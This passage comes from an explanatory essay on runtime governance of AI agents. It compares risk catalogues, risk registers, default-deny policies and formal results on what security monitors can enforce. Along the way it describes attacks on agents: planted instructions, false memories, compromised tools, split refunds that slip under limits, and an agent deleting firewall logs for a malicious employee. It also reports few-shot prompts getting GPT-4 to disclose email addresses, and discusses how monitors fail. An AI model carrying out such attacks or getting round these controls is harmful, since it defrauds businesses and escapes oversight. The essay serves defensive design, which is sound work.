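Management standards for AI are even less specific than the Top 10. The EU AI Act's requirements for providers of high-risk systems include accuracy, robustness and human oversight. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the impact of its AI and treat the risks. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) note that both texts assume someone can break "accuracy" or "fairness" down into measurable criteria, but offer little guidance on how to do it.

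The company with the purchasing agent could therefore have an AI policy, an impact assessment and minutes of every review meeting, while its agent can still order from anyone. Koch describes this gap. Some clauses in such texts are specific enough for a machine to test, but the organisation has to supply most of the detail.

Defenders of these standards would say that the openness is deliberate. The same standard has to fit a hospital's triage system and a purchasing agent, and its writers can't know which tools either system will call. They can state an aim and require the organisation to choose a mechanism, and an auditor can then judge whether the choice was adequate. This division of labour is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the auditor. A company can pass with no control on the agent if the auditor checks only that the documents exist.

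### Harms that look normal to a filter

In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue that some harms contain nothing a filter could catch. They note that guardrails run every time somebody uses the system, so developers tend to choose cheap and fast methods such as word filters. But an AI system can give plausible but wrong medical or financial advice, or treat a protected group worse than others, without using a banned word.

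Air Canada's chatbot gave misleading advice when it made up a refund policy, which the airline had to honour. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) puts the refund at only US$482, but the airline also paid legal costs, lost public trust and suspended the chatbot. A filter for abuse or threats would have let the chatbot's answer through, because it was a polite reply to an ordinary question. A check that compares each answer with the airline's published policy might have caught the mistake, although Burt and colleagues consider such checks technically limited.

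Biased effect is harder still, because it may not appear in any single output. Suppose an AI system screens job applications from two equally qualified groups and invites 30% of one group to interview but only 18% of the other. After 50 applications from each group, it has invited 15 people from the first and 9 from the second. Even if the system treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. After 200 applications from each group, the counts are 60 and 36, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 times. By then the system has rejected 164 people from the second group.

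A monitor could calculate the two rates, but it would need data on each applicant's group, which a filter on outgoing letters usually doesn't have. Somebody would also have to decide how large a gap is acceptable and what to do about the people already rejected.

Burt and colleagues work for the vendor Luminos.AI, and their argument is narrower than its headline. They use "guardrails" to mean filters on what a model says. A rule that allows orders only to approved suppliers doesn't depend on the tone of the agent's message, so their examples don't count against it. But their case is strong for advice and decisions about people. They also point out that red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, concentrates on malicious input and misses most of the risks in ordinary use, such as when a customer asks an airline about refunds.

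One suggestion is that a governance team ask its engineers which risks the guardrails leave out, how consistently the guardrails work, what evidence supports them and what happens when they fail. The first question is the most useful here because its answer lists the risks that somebody has to manage another way.

### What mitigations consist of

If most risks called for a runtime check, published advice on AI risk would presumably include many such checks. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025 by governments, standards bodies and research organisations. It defines a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, and sorts the 831 into four categories. The examples in the table come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*,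 which presents the same database.

| Category | Mitigations | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | third-party audits, gradual release to users, incident response plans |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | risk registers, triggers for pausing a deployment |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | system documentation, incident reports, appeal processes |
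| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | protection of model weights, input and output filters, watermarks |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | "avoiding hype" |

The 12% is not the share that a runtime guardrail could enforce. Filters belong to two subcategories that together contain 60 mitigations, about 7% of the total, but those subcategories also include watermarks and methods for retraining a model. The operational category also contains some measures that software can carry out at runtime, such as automated misuse detection.

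The collection also relies heavily on two documents, NIST's supplement on generative AI and a British government paper on frontier AI, which supply 373 of the 831 mitigations (45%). All 13 frameworks advise organisations, mainly those that develop or deploy the most capable models, so it's unsurprising that they recommend organisational measures. Saeri and colleagues caution that their taxonomy records which mitigations exist but doesn't assess whether they work. The database is good evidence that experts see many jobs for people in managing AI risk, but it provides little evidence of how much harm those jobs prevent.

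Popchanovska and colleagues instead studied how people responded to AI incidents. They combined three public incident collections, with 9,705 news articles in all, and used the language model GPT-5-mini to extract any responses each article mentioned. About 6,900 articles yielded usable material. The model then assigned each set of responses up to five labels, using the MIT taxonomy's 23 subcategories and nine that the researchers had added.

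Of the 23,994 labels for what people did after an incident, 14,365 (60%) belonged to the subcategories of the original taxonomy, which was built from 13 expert frameworks. The other 9,629 (40%) had no place in that taxonomy and required new subcategories, including feature withdrawals, lawsuits, regulators' investigations, compensation, and denial of responsibility. The paper's figure of a 67% expansion is the second number divided by the first.

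In one case, newspapers reported disturbing videos on YouTube's app for children. YouTube apologised, removed more than 50 channels, stopped running advertisements on over 3.5 million videos, put age limits on some content and began using machine learning to find the worst of it. Only the age limits and the machine learning resemble runtime guardrails, and YouTube also promised that thousands of people would flag content around the clock.

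The labels are less certain than they might seem from their number. The researchers checked 300 randomly chosen texts by hand and found that different prompts changed each category's share by only 1 to 3%. Such small differences show that the model was consistent, but a consistent model can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. Saeri and colleagues found that earlier models sometimes missed mitigations, merged several into one or invented them, so people did the final extraction for the MIT database.

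News reports also rarely cover successful guardrails, because a rule that stops an agent from deleting a database leaves no incident to report. The study therefore describes what happens after prevention has failed, when the remaining options are apologies, lawsuits and withdrawals. Despite its title, it doesn't measure which responses worked, and it counts denial as a mitigation even though denial doesn't repair the harm.

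### Registers that nobody acts on

The obvious objection to keeping catalogues for review is that a risk register does not stop commands from running. A company can list and rate its risks, then file the document away until the next audit. Some of the evidence for this worry comes from people who favour review. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a July draft of the database study, warns that organisations may do almost anything about AI risk and call it "risk management". It cites a 2023 survey in which 26% of AI experts answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, the highest rate for any practice in the survey. Galdon Clavell and colleagues count at least 74 AI risk taxonomies and write that a taxonomy nobody can put into operation "functions as a glossary".

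A useful register commits particular people to act. A named owner can change the system's design, pay for more testing or switch the system off, none of which a filter can do. A threshold agreed in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away, because the owner has already said what number would be too high. A review date forces the company to reassess the risk after the model, the suppliers or the law have changed, while a filter keeps applying the old rule. If the company also offers an appeal process, it can hear from people its system has harmed, including those whose cases no monitor flagged.

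Audits can also find weaknesses that nobody would see in a single exchange. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, of the audit firm Eticas, cite published tests of GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The testers put email addresses into the model's context and checked whether it would reveal them. It never did when they simply asked, but it did 51% of the time after they showed it one example of a model revealing an address, and 84% of the time after three examples.

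Eticas converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5, giving 1, 4 and 5 here, and bases the grade on the worst result. The model gets an E, the lowest grade. The average disclosure rate, 45%, would have hidden the most useful finding, that the model's refusals fell sharply after a single example. The thresholds also depend on how the data leak. The top severity starts at a 60% disclosure rate for data that a user has put into the conversation, but at 30% for personal data memorised in training, because the user has no idea that those data are exposed. These cut-offs are the firm's own first attempt, and another auditor might set them elsewhere. A filter that blocks email addresses could still be worth having, but it would not show how easily the model can be made to disclose them.

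The same elements can make a register row useful. The invented row below, for the purchasing agent, covers the fairness requirement that could not be turned into a rule.

| Field | Register row |
|---|---|
| Catalogue entry | Unfair output |
| Scenario | The agent ranks small suppliers below large ones that offer the same price and delivery record, so the small suppliers lose orders |
| Reason for no runtime rule | One ranking is only a column of names; a pattern appears across many rankings |
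| Owner | Head of procurement |
| Rating | Medium likelihood, high impact |
| Treatment | The owner approves any change to the ranking method; a supplier can ask a buyer to review its position |
| Measure | Each quarter, internal audit draws 200 pairs of one small and one large supplier, matched on price and delivery, and counts how often the small one ranks lower |
| Thresholds | At 115 or more, the owner investigates within ten working days; at 130 or more, buyers rank by hand until the owner approves a new method |
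| Evidence | The sample, the count and the owner's signed decision |
| Open question | Which other suppliers might lose out, for example by region or age of firm? |
| Remaining risk accepted by | Chief operating officer, until the next review |
| Next review | 15 January 2027, or earlier if the model or the method changes |

If size made no difference, the small supplier would rank lower in about 100 of the 200 pairs, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7. The count would then reach the threshold of 115 by chance in about 2% of quarters, so the owner would rarely investigate without cause. If the agent ranked the small supplier lower 60% of the time, the count would reach 115 in nearly four quarters out of five. The audit would often miss a much weaker bias, so a company that wanted to detect one would need a larger sample.

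An agent that treated small suppliers well but penalized every firm from one region would still pass this audit. Unlike with a runtime rule, passing doesn't settle the matter, because the row also requires a person to consider the open question by a certain date. How much time the head of procurement spends on it depends on the company.

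## The case for writing policy from permitted actions

A hidden instruction on a web page, a false memory and a forged message from another agent could each lead a purchasing agent to pay the wrong company. OWASP's agent list has a separate entry for each (ASI01, ASI06 and ASI07), so a team that works through the list would write at least three checks. A team that starts from the agent's job could instead write one rule, that the agent may pay only suppliers on the approved list, and have the guardrail refuse every other payment.

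The best argument for this approach is that the rule works whatever made the agent attempt the payment, including an attack that no catalogue lists. Attackers can keep finding new ways to mislead a model, but the company chooses the agent's tools and can review each one. The rule covers only payments made through those tools, so an agent that can run its own code may find another way to move money.

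Default deny, which Microsoft's starter packs also apply, makes some mistakes easier to notice. A team that forgets to permit an action will find out when a task fails and somebody complains, whereas a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

On this view, a team uses the catalogue to test a policy it has already written. For each entry, the team assumes that the attack on the model has succeeded and works out what the agent could still do. Under ASI06, for example, a false memory might give the purchasing agent a new bank account for a supplier on the approved list. The payment rule would allow the payment because the supplier is approved, so the team would learn that the rule has to check the account number as well as the name.

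### Official and industry guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends that organisations give each agent the least access its task requires and restrict it to an approved list of tools and versions. It also recommends that a central policy service check the agent's identity and permissions at every request. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, released the guidance on 1 May 2026 with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026).

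An invented example shows why an agent's permissions need repeated checks. A support agent receives broad access at start-up, and an attacker later compromises a scheduling component that it uses. Because the agent still relies on its stored permissions, the attacker can reach account functions that should have required a new check each time.

The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records, before the agent takes them. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, rather than leaving that decision to the agent.

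Besides permissions, the agencies recommend deny lists, prompt-injection filters and monitoring for unusual behaviour. For now, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out an agent that pays suppliers. They recommend OWASP's and MITRE's catalogues for threat modelling before deployment, but warn, referring to ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 LLM list, that such lists may miss attacks unique to agents. The advisory's reading list includes the OWASP agent list, but the agencies do not assess it.

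The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) put more weight on default deny, and call its use at the tool call the most critical architectural pattern for agent security. They suggest implementing it with the policy language Cedar or the policy engine Open Policy Agent. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on their September 2026 guidance, by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of SANS and three AWS specialists.

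Under their guidance, high-impact actions go to a person whatever the confidence score, while low-impact actions with high confidence run unattended. Ignoring confidence makes sense for high-impact actions because an agent that has accepted an attacker's instructions may be very confident about them. Default deny also works from the first day, whereas a monitor for unusual behaviour needs at least 30 days of data before a team can tune its rules, and the riskiest agents are already running by then.

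AWS has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells a gateway that enforces Cedar policies. AWS's *Agentic security* presents the guidance as a chapter in a SANS eBook, and the SANS Institute labels the accompanying session as sponsored by AWS.

### AgenticRei: permissions with duties attached

Most policy engines decide only whether an action may go ahead. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, argue that companies also need rules about what must happen afterwards. Their prototype, AgenticRei, uses a policy language called Rei, which draws on deontic logic, the logic of permission and duty. Rei has four main kinds of rule:

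- A permission lets an actor carry out an action under stated conditions.
- A prohibition forbids an action.
- An obligation creates a duty, often as a consequence of a permitted action.
- A dispensation releases an actor from a duty in particular circumstances.

One example rule lets an agent install software on a managed machine but requires the agent to notify the chief information security officer.

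In the extract step, a program outside the model intercepts the request and reduces it to a subject (the agent), an action (install) and a resource (the machine). It also collects any credentials sent with the request and discards those from issuers that are not trusted under the policy.

In the evaluate step, a rule engine looks for rules that match the three parts and returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default-deny". It returns "default-deny" if no rule matches or if there is an error or timeout. Here it finds the permission and the duty attached to it.

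In the apply step, the software lets the installation run and adds the obligation's text to the result the agent receives. A separate component records the obligation with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it. If the engine had refused the request, the agent would have received a message about the policy violation instead.

The engine can reliably create the duty, but it can't make the model fulfil it. The software is already installed by the time anyone hears about a missed deadline. That is acceptable for a notification, but a safety check on the package would have to come before installation.

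Rei also lets a policy author state which of two conflicting rules wins. In a payments example, one rule prohibits high-value payments, and a higher-priority rule permits them if the treasury has issued an approval credential. Joshi and colleagues say ordinary policy engines cannot express a similar rule for data exports. That claim seems too strong, because Cedar allows an exception inside a prohibition, which could produce the same verdict. But Cedar has no separate priority rule that a higher authority can control, and no obligations.

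Rei can also apply a rule to a whole class of resources. For example, a policy that forbids reading protected health information covers genetic test results without a new rule, as long as someone has correctly classified them as a kind of health information.

In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, including the lookup of any obligations. The query took less than one millisecond, and the rest was communication between programs. Joshi and colleagues report no test against attacks, and they are still connecting the prototype to production agent systems. The prototype simulates the credential check by matching the issuer instead of verifying a cryptographic signature, so a forged approval with the right issuer would presumably pass.

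The AgenticRei paper compares its system to access control in an operating system, which limits what a malicious program can do but can't prevent an attacker from tricking a user into running it. Likewise, the paper does not claim that AgenticRei protects the model's reasoning. In an attack described in ATLAS, AgenticRei acts at the impact stage, regardless of which earlier technique succeeded.

### Which AIUC-1 controls it can enforce

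Joshi and colleagues also apply AgenticRei to AIUC-1, the agent standard from the insurance market. They cite one control, B006, by its full number and the others only by group letter.

| AIUC-1 control | What AgenticRei does |
|---|---|
| A: limit access to data and keep customers' data apart | sets conditions on the resource |
| B006: prevent unauthorised agent actions | applies prohibitions and default deny |
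| C: flag high-risk actions for human review | requires a credential that a person has issued |
| D: restrict unsafe tool calls | prohibits classes of tool call |
| E: log activity and assign accountability | records each decision with the matching rule and the policy version |

AgenticRei claims to cover only the controls that it can express as constraints on an agent's actions, and it doesn't list the rest. By that test, it leaves out duties that fall on the organisation, such as commissioning outside tests or training staff. It also leaves out what an agent tells a customer, because it intercepts only tool calls and messages between agents, so it would not have stopped Air Canada's chatbot from inventing a refund policy.

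Even the controls in the table need some human work. For example, a credential can show that a treasury officer approved a payment, but not that the officer read the invoice. Joshi and colleagues therefore say that deploying the rules achieves conformance "in part".

### Sorting actions by their consequences

A guardrail can't apply a rule about an action unless it recognises the action. *CAVA* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of `git push origin main`, which publishes code. The command `bash -c "git push origin main"` does the same thing, but a rule that checks only the first word would miss it because that word is `bash`, not `git`. A rule that searches the whole text for dangerous phrases would flag a harmless search through documentation for the words "kubectl delete".

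CAVA (Canonical Action Verification and Attestation) converts each request into a standard record, C(*a*), with fields such as the tool, the operation, the target and whether anyone can reverse the action. It puts selected fields into a fixed order (canon) and applies a hash function (H), which turns them into a short code:

F(*a*) = H(canon(C(*a*)))

The result is a fingerprint of the action. A person's approval applies to the fingerprint, so both forms of the `git` command can share an approval, while a push to a different branch needs a new one. The fields Wang lists do not include a sum of money, although the record has room for extra metadata. A team using CAVA for payments would need to make sure the fingerprint included the amount, because otherwise an approval for $620 might also cover $6,200.

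Wang then sorts actions into nine classes by operational consequence, regardless of the model's intention or the attack that led to the action.

| Class | Example | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | a database query | usually allow or log, unless it involves sensitive data |
| Build and preparation | a dry run | often allow, or simulate first |
| Deployment | publishing code | require approval and record the outcome |
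| Infrastructure change | a new firewall setting | keep a reliable record and evidence for undoing the change |
| Database change | deleting records | require a clear target and approval, and disclose whether the change is reversible |
| Identity and authority | granting a permission | trace the authority; require two approvers in high-impact cases |
| Payment and obligation | a refund | keep a tamper-evident receipt and disclose the financial system involved |
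| Data boundary | a public share | check the destination and the account |
| Web3 settlement | a cryptocurrency transfer | bind the transfer to a cryptographic record of intent |

These classes give a team a starting point for deciding which actions need a person, even if the team can't foresee why an agent might attempt them. But the classes are crude. A $5 refund and a $5 million transfer belong to the same class, so the team still has to set limits within it.

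Wang tested CAVA on 384 variants of 96 scenarios, and it scored perfectly on all nine measures. A policy that matched the literal text caught none of the disguised commands. Wang designed both the system and the benchmark, and the company behind CAVA sells a managed version, so the perfect scores show mainly that CAVA handles the cases its designer had in mind. Wang presents the results as evidence about these examples only, and acknowledges that a correctly verified action can still be a bad decision.

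### A refund tool under default deny

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a short example policy that lets only a user called John issue refunds and limits their size. The gateway denies everything that no rule permits, and a matching prohibition overrides any permission. The policy doesn't quite match its written requirement, which allows refunds of $500 or less. Its condition tests for less than $500, so John can't refund exactly $500.

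In a related test from AWS, the refund request contains an order number, an amount of $750 and the reason "Defective product". The policy should deny the request because of the amount. It does not check whether the product was defective, so a request with a false reason would pass if the amount were small enough.

Suppose a web shop builds a more careful policy for its support agent. Each refund must be for the logged-in customer's own order, can't exceed the order's price, and must go back to the card used to pay. The agent may refund up to $500 by itself, a person must approve any larger refund, and the guardrail refuses everything else.

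| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email leads the agent to refund $4,000 on a $90 order | refused, because the refund exceeds the price |
| A false memory gives the agent a different card for the customer | refused, because that card did not pay |
| The agent tries to issue a gift card instead | refused, because no rule permits gift cards |
| A customer returns a broken washing machine that cost $620 | waits for a person |
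| An honest customer has closed the card that paid | refused |
| A customer asks for a $900 refund in two parts of $450 | both parts allowed |
| A customer claims that $180 headphones arrived broken, but they work and the customer keeps them | allowed |

The policy stops three attacks without any rule about emails, memories or prompt injection. The split refund gets past it because each part is below the $500 limit. The shop can fix this by counting earlier refunds on the same order towards the limit, as long as its software supplies the running total with each request.

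The headphone fraud is much harder to stop. The customer bought the headphones, and the refund matches the price and goes back to the right card. The only false statement is that the headphones are broken, and the guardrail has no information about their condition. The shop could wait until the delivery company scans a returned parcel, but a dishonest customer could send an empty box, and honest customers would wait longer for their money.

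The shop can at least limit its losses. If it allows each account no more than three unattended refunds a year, a dishonest customer could take at most $1,500 a year per account. Someone with 40 accounts could still take $60,000, so the shop would also need to look for patterns across accounts.

### Permissions that are too broad or too narrow

The refund policy has fairly narrow permissions, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent with much broader ones. It installs security updates and is allowed to write almost anywhere in the file system. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions let it delete the logs, even though the employee is not in the privileged IT group. Default deny does not prevent this, because the company has already permitted the harmful action.

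In another of their scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts so that people do not have to keep granting it permissions. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends making permissions more precise through controls outside the agent that can check individual parameters of a tool call. The update agent, for example, could have permission to write to program folders but not to logs. The SANS and AWS guidance also advises against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. This would help with Microsoft's example of the customer list posted to Slack.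 Neither measure would detect the false claim about the headphones.

Permissions can also widen gradually. Joshi and colleagues describe financial companies that relax an agent's confirmation requirements until it has far more authority than anyone deliberately gave it. They would put the payment limit in the policy, so that raising it requires authorisation and leaves a record. A manager under pressure might still approve the increase, but an auditor could find out who approved it and when.

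Narrow permissions create a different problem because they can block legitimate work. The payments policy that Joshi and colleagues print contains no permission for ordinary small payments. Under default deny, the agent could not pay a $50 invoice without treasury approval unless another policy allowed it. This mistake is easy to find and fix, but a team with hundreds of legitimate tasks would have to fix many like it.

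Sending more decisions to people also takes time. Suppose the web shop receives 2,000 refund requests a month, including 200 for more than $500 and 1,200 for more than $100. If each review takes five minutes, a $500 limit requires about 17 hours a month and a $100 limit requires 100 hours. AWS warns of reviewer fatigue and recommends keeping human approval for decisions with serious consequences.

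AWS would then let an agent gain more freedom, one type of operation at a time. The company records what the agent recommended, what the reviewer decided and what happened afterwards. If the results are good for long enough, the company can replace prior approval with later review, and eventually let the agent handle that type of operation alone. It can restore human approval if the results get worse. Some limits stay permanently because the possible harm is too great.

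This is a sensible way to widen a strict policy, but it depends on the quality of the records. Reviewers who approve everything will appear to agree with the agent even when it is wrong. The company therefore needs to rely mainly on what happened afterwards, which the shop may never find out in the case of the headphones.

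## What makes an entry detectable or blockable

The web shop's guardrail could stop a $4,000 refund on a $90 order, but it could not stop a refund for headphones that still worked. People who want a check for every catalogue entry expect most entries to be blockable, like the oversized refund, while people who keep catalogues for review expect most not to be. A team that starts from permitted actions also has to know which conditions its guardrail can test.

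Long before AI agents existed, computer scientists studied what monitors such as firewalls and operating system access controls can enforce. Their results apply to any guardrail that watches a program's steps. They limit which entries can become blocking rules, however good the engineering, and an entry within those limits may still be hard to enforce.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce by halting

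*Enforceable Security Policies* (Fred Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch one run of a program and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can use only the steps taken so far, not what the program will do next or would have done with different input. The paper proves that these monitors can enforce only "safety properties", which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens".

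"Safety" has a technical meaning here. Write a run as a sequence of steps σ, and its first *i* steps as σ[..*i*]. A rule P is a safety property if, for every run σ:

σ breaks P ⇒ there is an *i* such that every run beginning with σ[..*i*] breaks P

Every violation happens at a definite step, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair it. The monitor can therefore let the program run until that step and then block the step.

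One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. For an agent, the rule might be "no network send after reading a secret file". A monitor for this rule needs only two states:

| Monitor's state | Agent reads a secret file | Agent sends to the network | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (at the start) | allow, and change to "exposed" | allow | allow |
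| Exposed | allow | halt | allow |

Suppose an agent sends a calendar invitation, opens the salary file and then tries to post a summary to Slack. The invitation passes because the monitor is still in the clean state. Opening the file changes the state to exposed, so the monitor halts the agent before it can post to Slack. A monitor like this could also block the leak in Microsoft's customer-list example, because it stores one fact about the session.

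The rule depends heavily on how it defines "send" and "read". Schneider points out that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the definition of "send" must cover them all. An agent could send an email, post to Slack, or request a web address that contains the secret. "Read" is just as difficult to define. If the agent saved a summary of the salary file in its memory last week, a monitor that starts each session in the clean state will miss the leak. The monitor also has to receive every relevant step, and the agent must not be able to alter the monitor's state.

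Even with perfect definitions, the rule blocks harmless messages, such as a lunch order sent after the agent has opened the salary file. The company wants to keep the file's contents from getting out, but Schneider shows that no halting monitor can enforce exactly that. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that guarantees it. Such rules can go as far as forbidding every action, so the company has to decide how much legitimate work it is willing to lose.

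Rules that require an action are also hard to enforce. AgenticRei's example policy requires an agent to notify the security officer after it installs software. Without a deadline, the agent can always send the notice later, so no single step breaks the rule. Schneider describes a similar case in online commerce. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

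When a team runs several halting monitors together, they enforce all their rules at once, so the team can write and test small rules separately instead of designing one large policy.

### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Many guardrails can delay or rewrite an action as well as refuse it. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker modelled a monitor, which they call an edit automaton, that can suppress actions the program attempts or insert its own. They proved that it can enforce practically every safety property that a halting monitor can, and some rules that are not safety properties.

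An editing monitor can enforce more policies than a halting monitor because it can hold actions back until it can determine that they are acceptable. Suppose an agent moves 50 laptops between two warehouses by subtracting them from one stock record and adding them to another. The company requires the total to stay the same, so the records break the rule between the subtraction and the addition. A halting monitor would have to stop the agent at the subtraction. An editing monitor can report to the agent that the subtraction went through, wait for the addition, and then release both. If the addition never comes, the stock records never change.

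Ligatti and colleagues call the rules that this method can enforce "infinite renewal properties". An infinite run satisfies such a rule exactly when it keeps returning to an acceptable state. Their examples include database transactions and a requirement that a program eventually perform an audit. A guardrail could enforce the duty to notify the security officer in the same way, by holding the installation until the notice has gone out or by sending the notice itself.

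They judge a monitor by two standards. It is sound if everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of every run that already obeyed the rule. If doing nothing breaks no rule, a guardrail that blocks everything is sound but not transparent.

The method fails when the agent needs a response from outside. In Ligatti and colleagues' email example, a monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, see what the program does with it, and then decide whether to send the message. Actions that depend on timing cause similar problems. A monitor may also be unable to insert an action because it lacks the necessary secret key.

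These limits matter a lot for agents, because companies want agents to write to customers, book travel and buy things. A guardrail usually has to allow or block such actions beforehand, based on whatever information is available.

### Requirements that compare many runs

Some requirements, called hyperproperties, apply to the whole set of runs that a system can produce. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes them from "trace properties", which each run satisfies or breaks by itself.

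Response times illustrate the difference between a trace property and a hyperproperty. "The mean response time in each run is below one second" is a trace property, and a run that averages three seconds breaks it. "The mean response time over all runs is below one second" is a hyperproperty. A run that averages three seconds may be acceptable if such runs are rare, so you can't tell from that run alone whether the system complies.

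Information leaks pose the same difficulty. Suppose an agent has read a confidential list of planned redundancies, and an employee asks it whether to sign up for a training course next spring. The agent answers "probably not". Whether the answer leaked anything depends on what the agent would have said if the list had been different, but the log contains only the answer it gave.

Clarkson and Schneider take their examples from computer security, but non-discrimination has the same structure. For a run *t* of a hiring system, let *x*(*t*) be everything about the applicant that ought to matter and *d*(*t*) the decision. One strict version of the requirement is:

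for all runs *t* and *t*′: *x*(*t*) = *x*(*t*′) ⇒ *d*(*t*) = *d*(*t*′)

It takes a pair of applications to break this rule, because one rejected application supplies only one *x* and one *d*. An auditor can create a pair by submitting the same application twice and changing only the applicant's group. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so the auditor would need many pairs. This testing suits a pre-deployment check or a quarterly audit much better than a filter on outgoing letters.

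A company can partly avoid the problem by defining a run as a longer period. If it treats a year of hiring as one run, a monitor can track each group's invitation rate and block further letters once the gap exceeds ten percentage points. This limit is a safety property, but the monitor would act only after many rejections. It also measures something different from the paired test, since two groups can have equal invitation rates even if the system treats many individuals unfairly.

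Blocking can even create a violation. Extra restrictions never violate a safety property, because a run that stops early has fewer chances to do the bad thing, but Clarkson and Schneider show that restrictions can violate a hyperproperty. They describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, chosen unpredictably. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy that its possible outputs don't depend on the secret. Blocking every run except those that output the secret bit leaves only runs that were possible before, but the system now reveals the secret every time.

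A badly chosen guardrail could similarly make a fair hiring system unfair. If a filter for abusive language wrongly flags one dialect more often than others, it will block more applications from people who speak that dialect. Each block might look like an ordinary false alarm, so the company would notice the pattern only if somebody compared how often each group was blocked.

### Seeing a step and controlling it

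Schneider's result doesn't guarantee that a monitor can enforce every safety property. He gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor can't prevent it because it can't stop time from passing.

In 2012, Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this problem into the theory. They divide a system's actions into those a monitor can control and those it can only observe, and compare two rules:

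- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three units of time.
- After a request, the system must deliver within three units of time.

Both rules are safety properties, and both involve a clock that the monitor can't control. The monitor can enforce the login rule because a login completes the violation, and it can refuse a login. When three time units have passed without a delivery, the system still complies with the delivery rule, but the next clock tick causes a violation that the monitor can detect but not prevent.

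A scenario is blockable if the guardrail can recognise and refuse the step that completes the harm. If the guardrail can detect a signal of the harm but can't prevent that step, the scenario is only detectable. Missing AgenticRei's deadline for notifying the security officer is only detectable, so the system raises an alert when the agent misses it. If the company instead requires the notice before the installation, installing without notice becomes the step that completes the violation, and the guardrail can refuse it. Rewriting a duty as a precondition often works for notices, approvals and checks, but not for duties that only make sense afterwards, such as reporting whether the new software caused any faults.

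The same step may be controllable from one position and only observable from another. Basin and colleagues mention the assignment of roles and permissions, which most parts of a system can observe but not prevent. If a manager gives the purchasing agent an administrator's role, the guardrail at the tool call can't revoke the role, but it can still block whatever the agent tries to do with it.

A website visited by other companies' agents has even less control. According to HUMAN Security, a vendor that protects such sites, tool misuse appears there as a spike in API use (requests from other programs), unexpected combinations of tools or unusual transactions. The site can refuse those requests, but it can't stop the agent or find out what its owner asked it to do.

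Basin and colleagues also show that software can sometimes make this judgement. If a team writes a rule as a finite-state machine, like the two-state monitor above, and lists the controllable actions, a program can determine whether the rule is enforceable and then build the monitor. This may be very slow for large rules. They also prove that no program can always give an answer for rules in a more expressive format, which adds an unlimited stack for memory. Still, many practical rules are small, so a guardrail product could warn an author that a new deadline rule will only raise alarms.

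### Koch's six criteria

Defining the bad step is often the hardest part of working with a catalogue entry, and the formal results assume that somebody has already done it. Koch proposed a rubric in April 2026 that covers this problem. Koch derives its six criteria partly from Schneider's work.

| Criterion | Favours a runtime rule | Favours another kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | the harm has to be prevented before the action runs | people can mainly judge the harm afterwards |
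| Observability before the action | a machine can see the necessary facts | important context is missing or emerges later |
| Determinacy of the rule | the policy can be a crisp operational rule | the policy needs open-ended interpretation or balancing |
| Judgement load | little social or ethical judgement | human judgement is central |
| Reversibility | mistakes are hard to undo | people can correct the action later |
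| Clarity of evidence | logs show clearly what the control did and who was responsible | the evidence is ambiguous |

Timing and reversibility mostly affect how badly a team needs a runtime rule, while the other four affect whether such a rule could work. Koch doesn't group them this way, but the difference matters because some harms are both urgent and impossible for a machine to recognise.

Observability requires a guardrail to know what an action will do as well as what it is called. Koch cites WebGuard, a study in which frontier models without special safeguards predicted the outcomes of web actions with less than 60% accuracy and recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Current models would probably do better, but a guardrail may still be unable to tell whether clicking a shop website's "Continue" button places an order.

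Koch also requires an intervention to be tolerable in daily work, although the rubric has no criterion for this. A rule that sends every outgoing email to a manager could score well on all six criteria, but staff would soon find a way around it.

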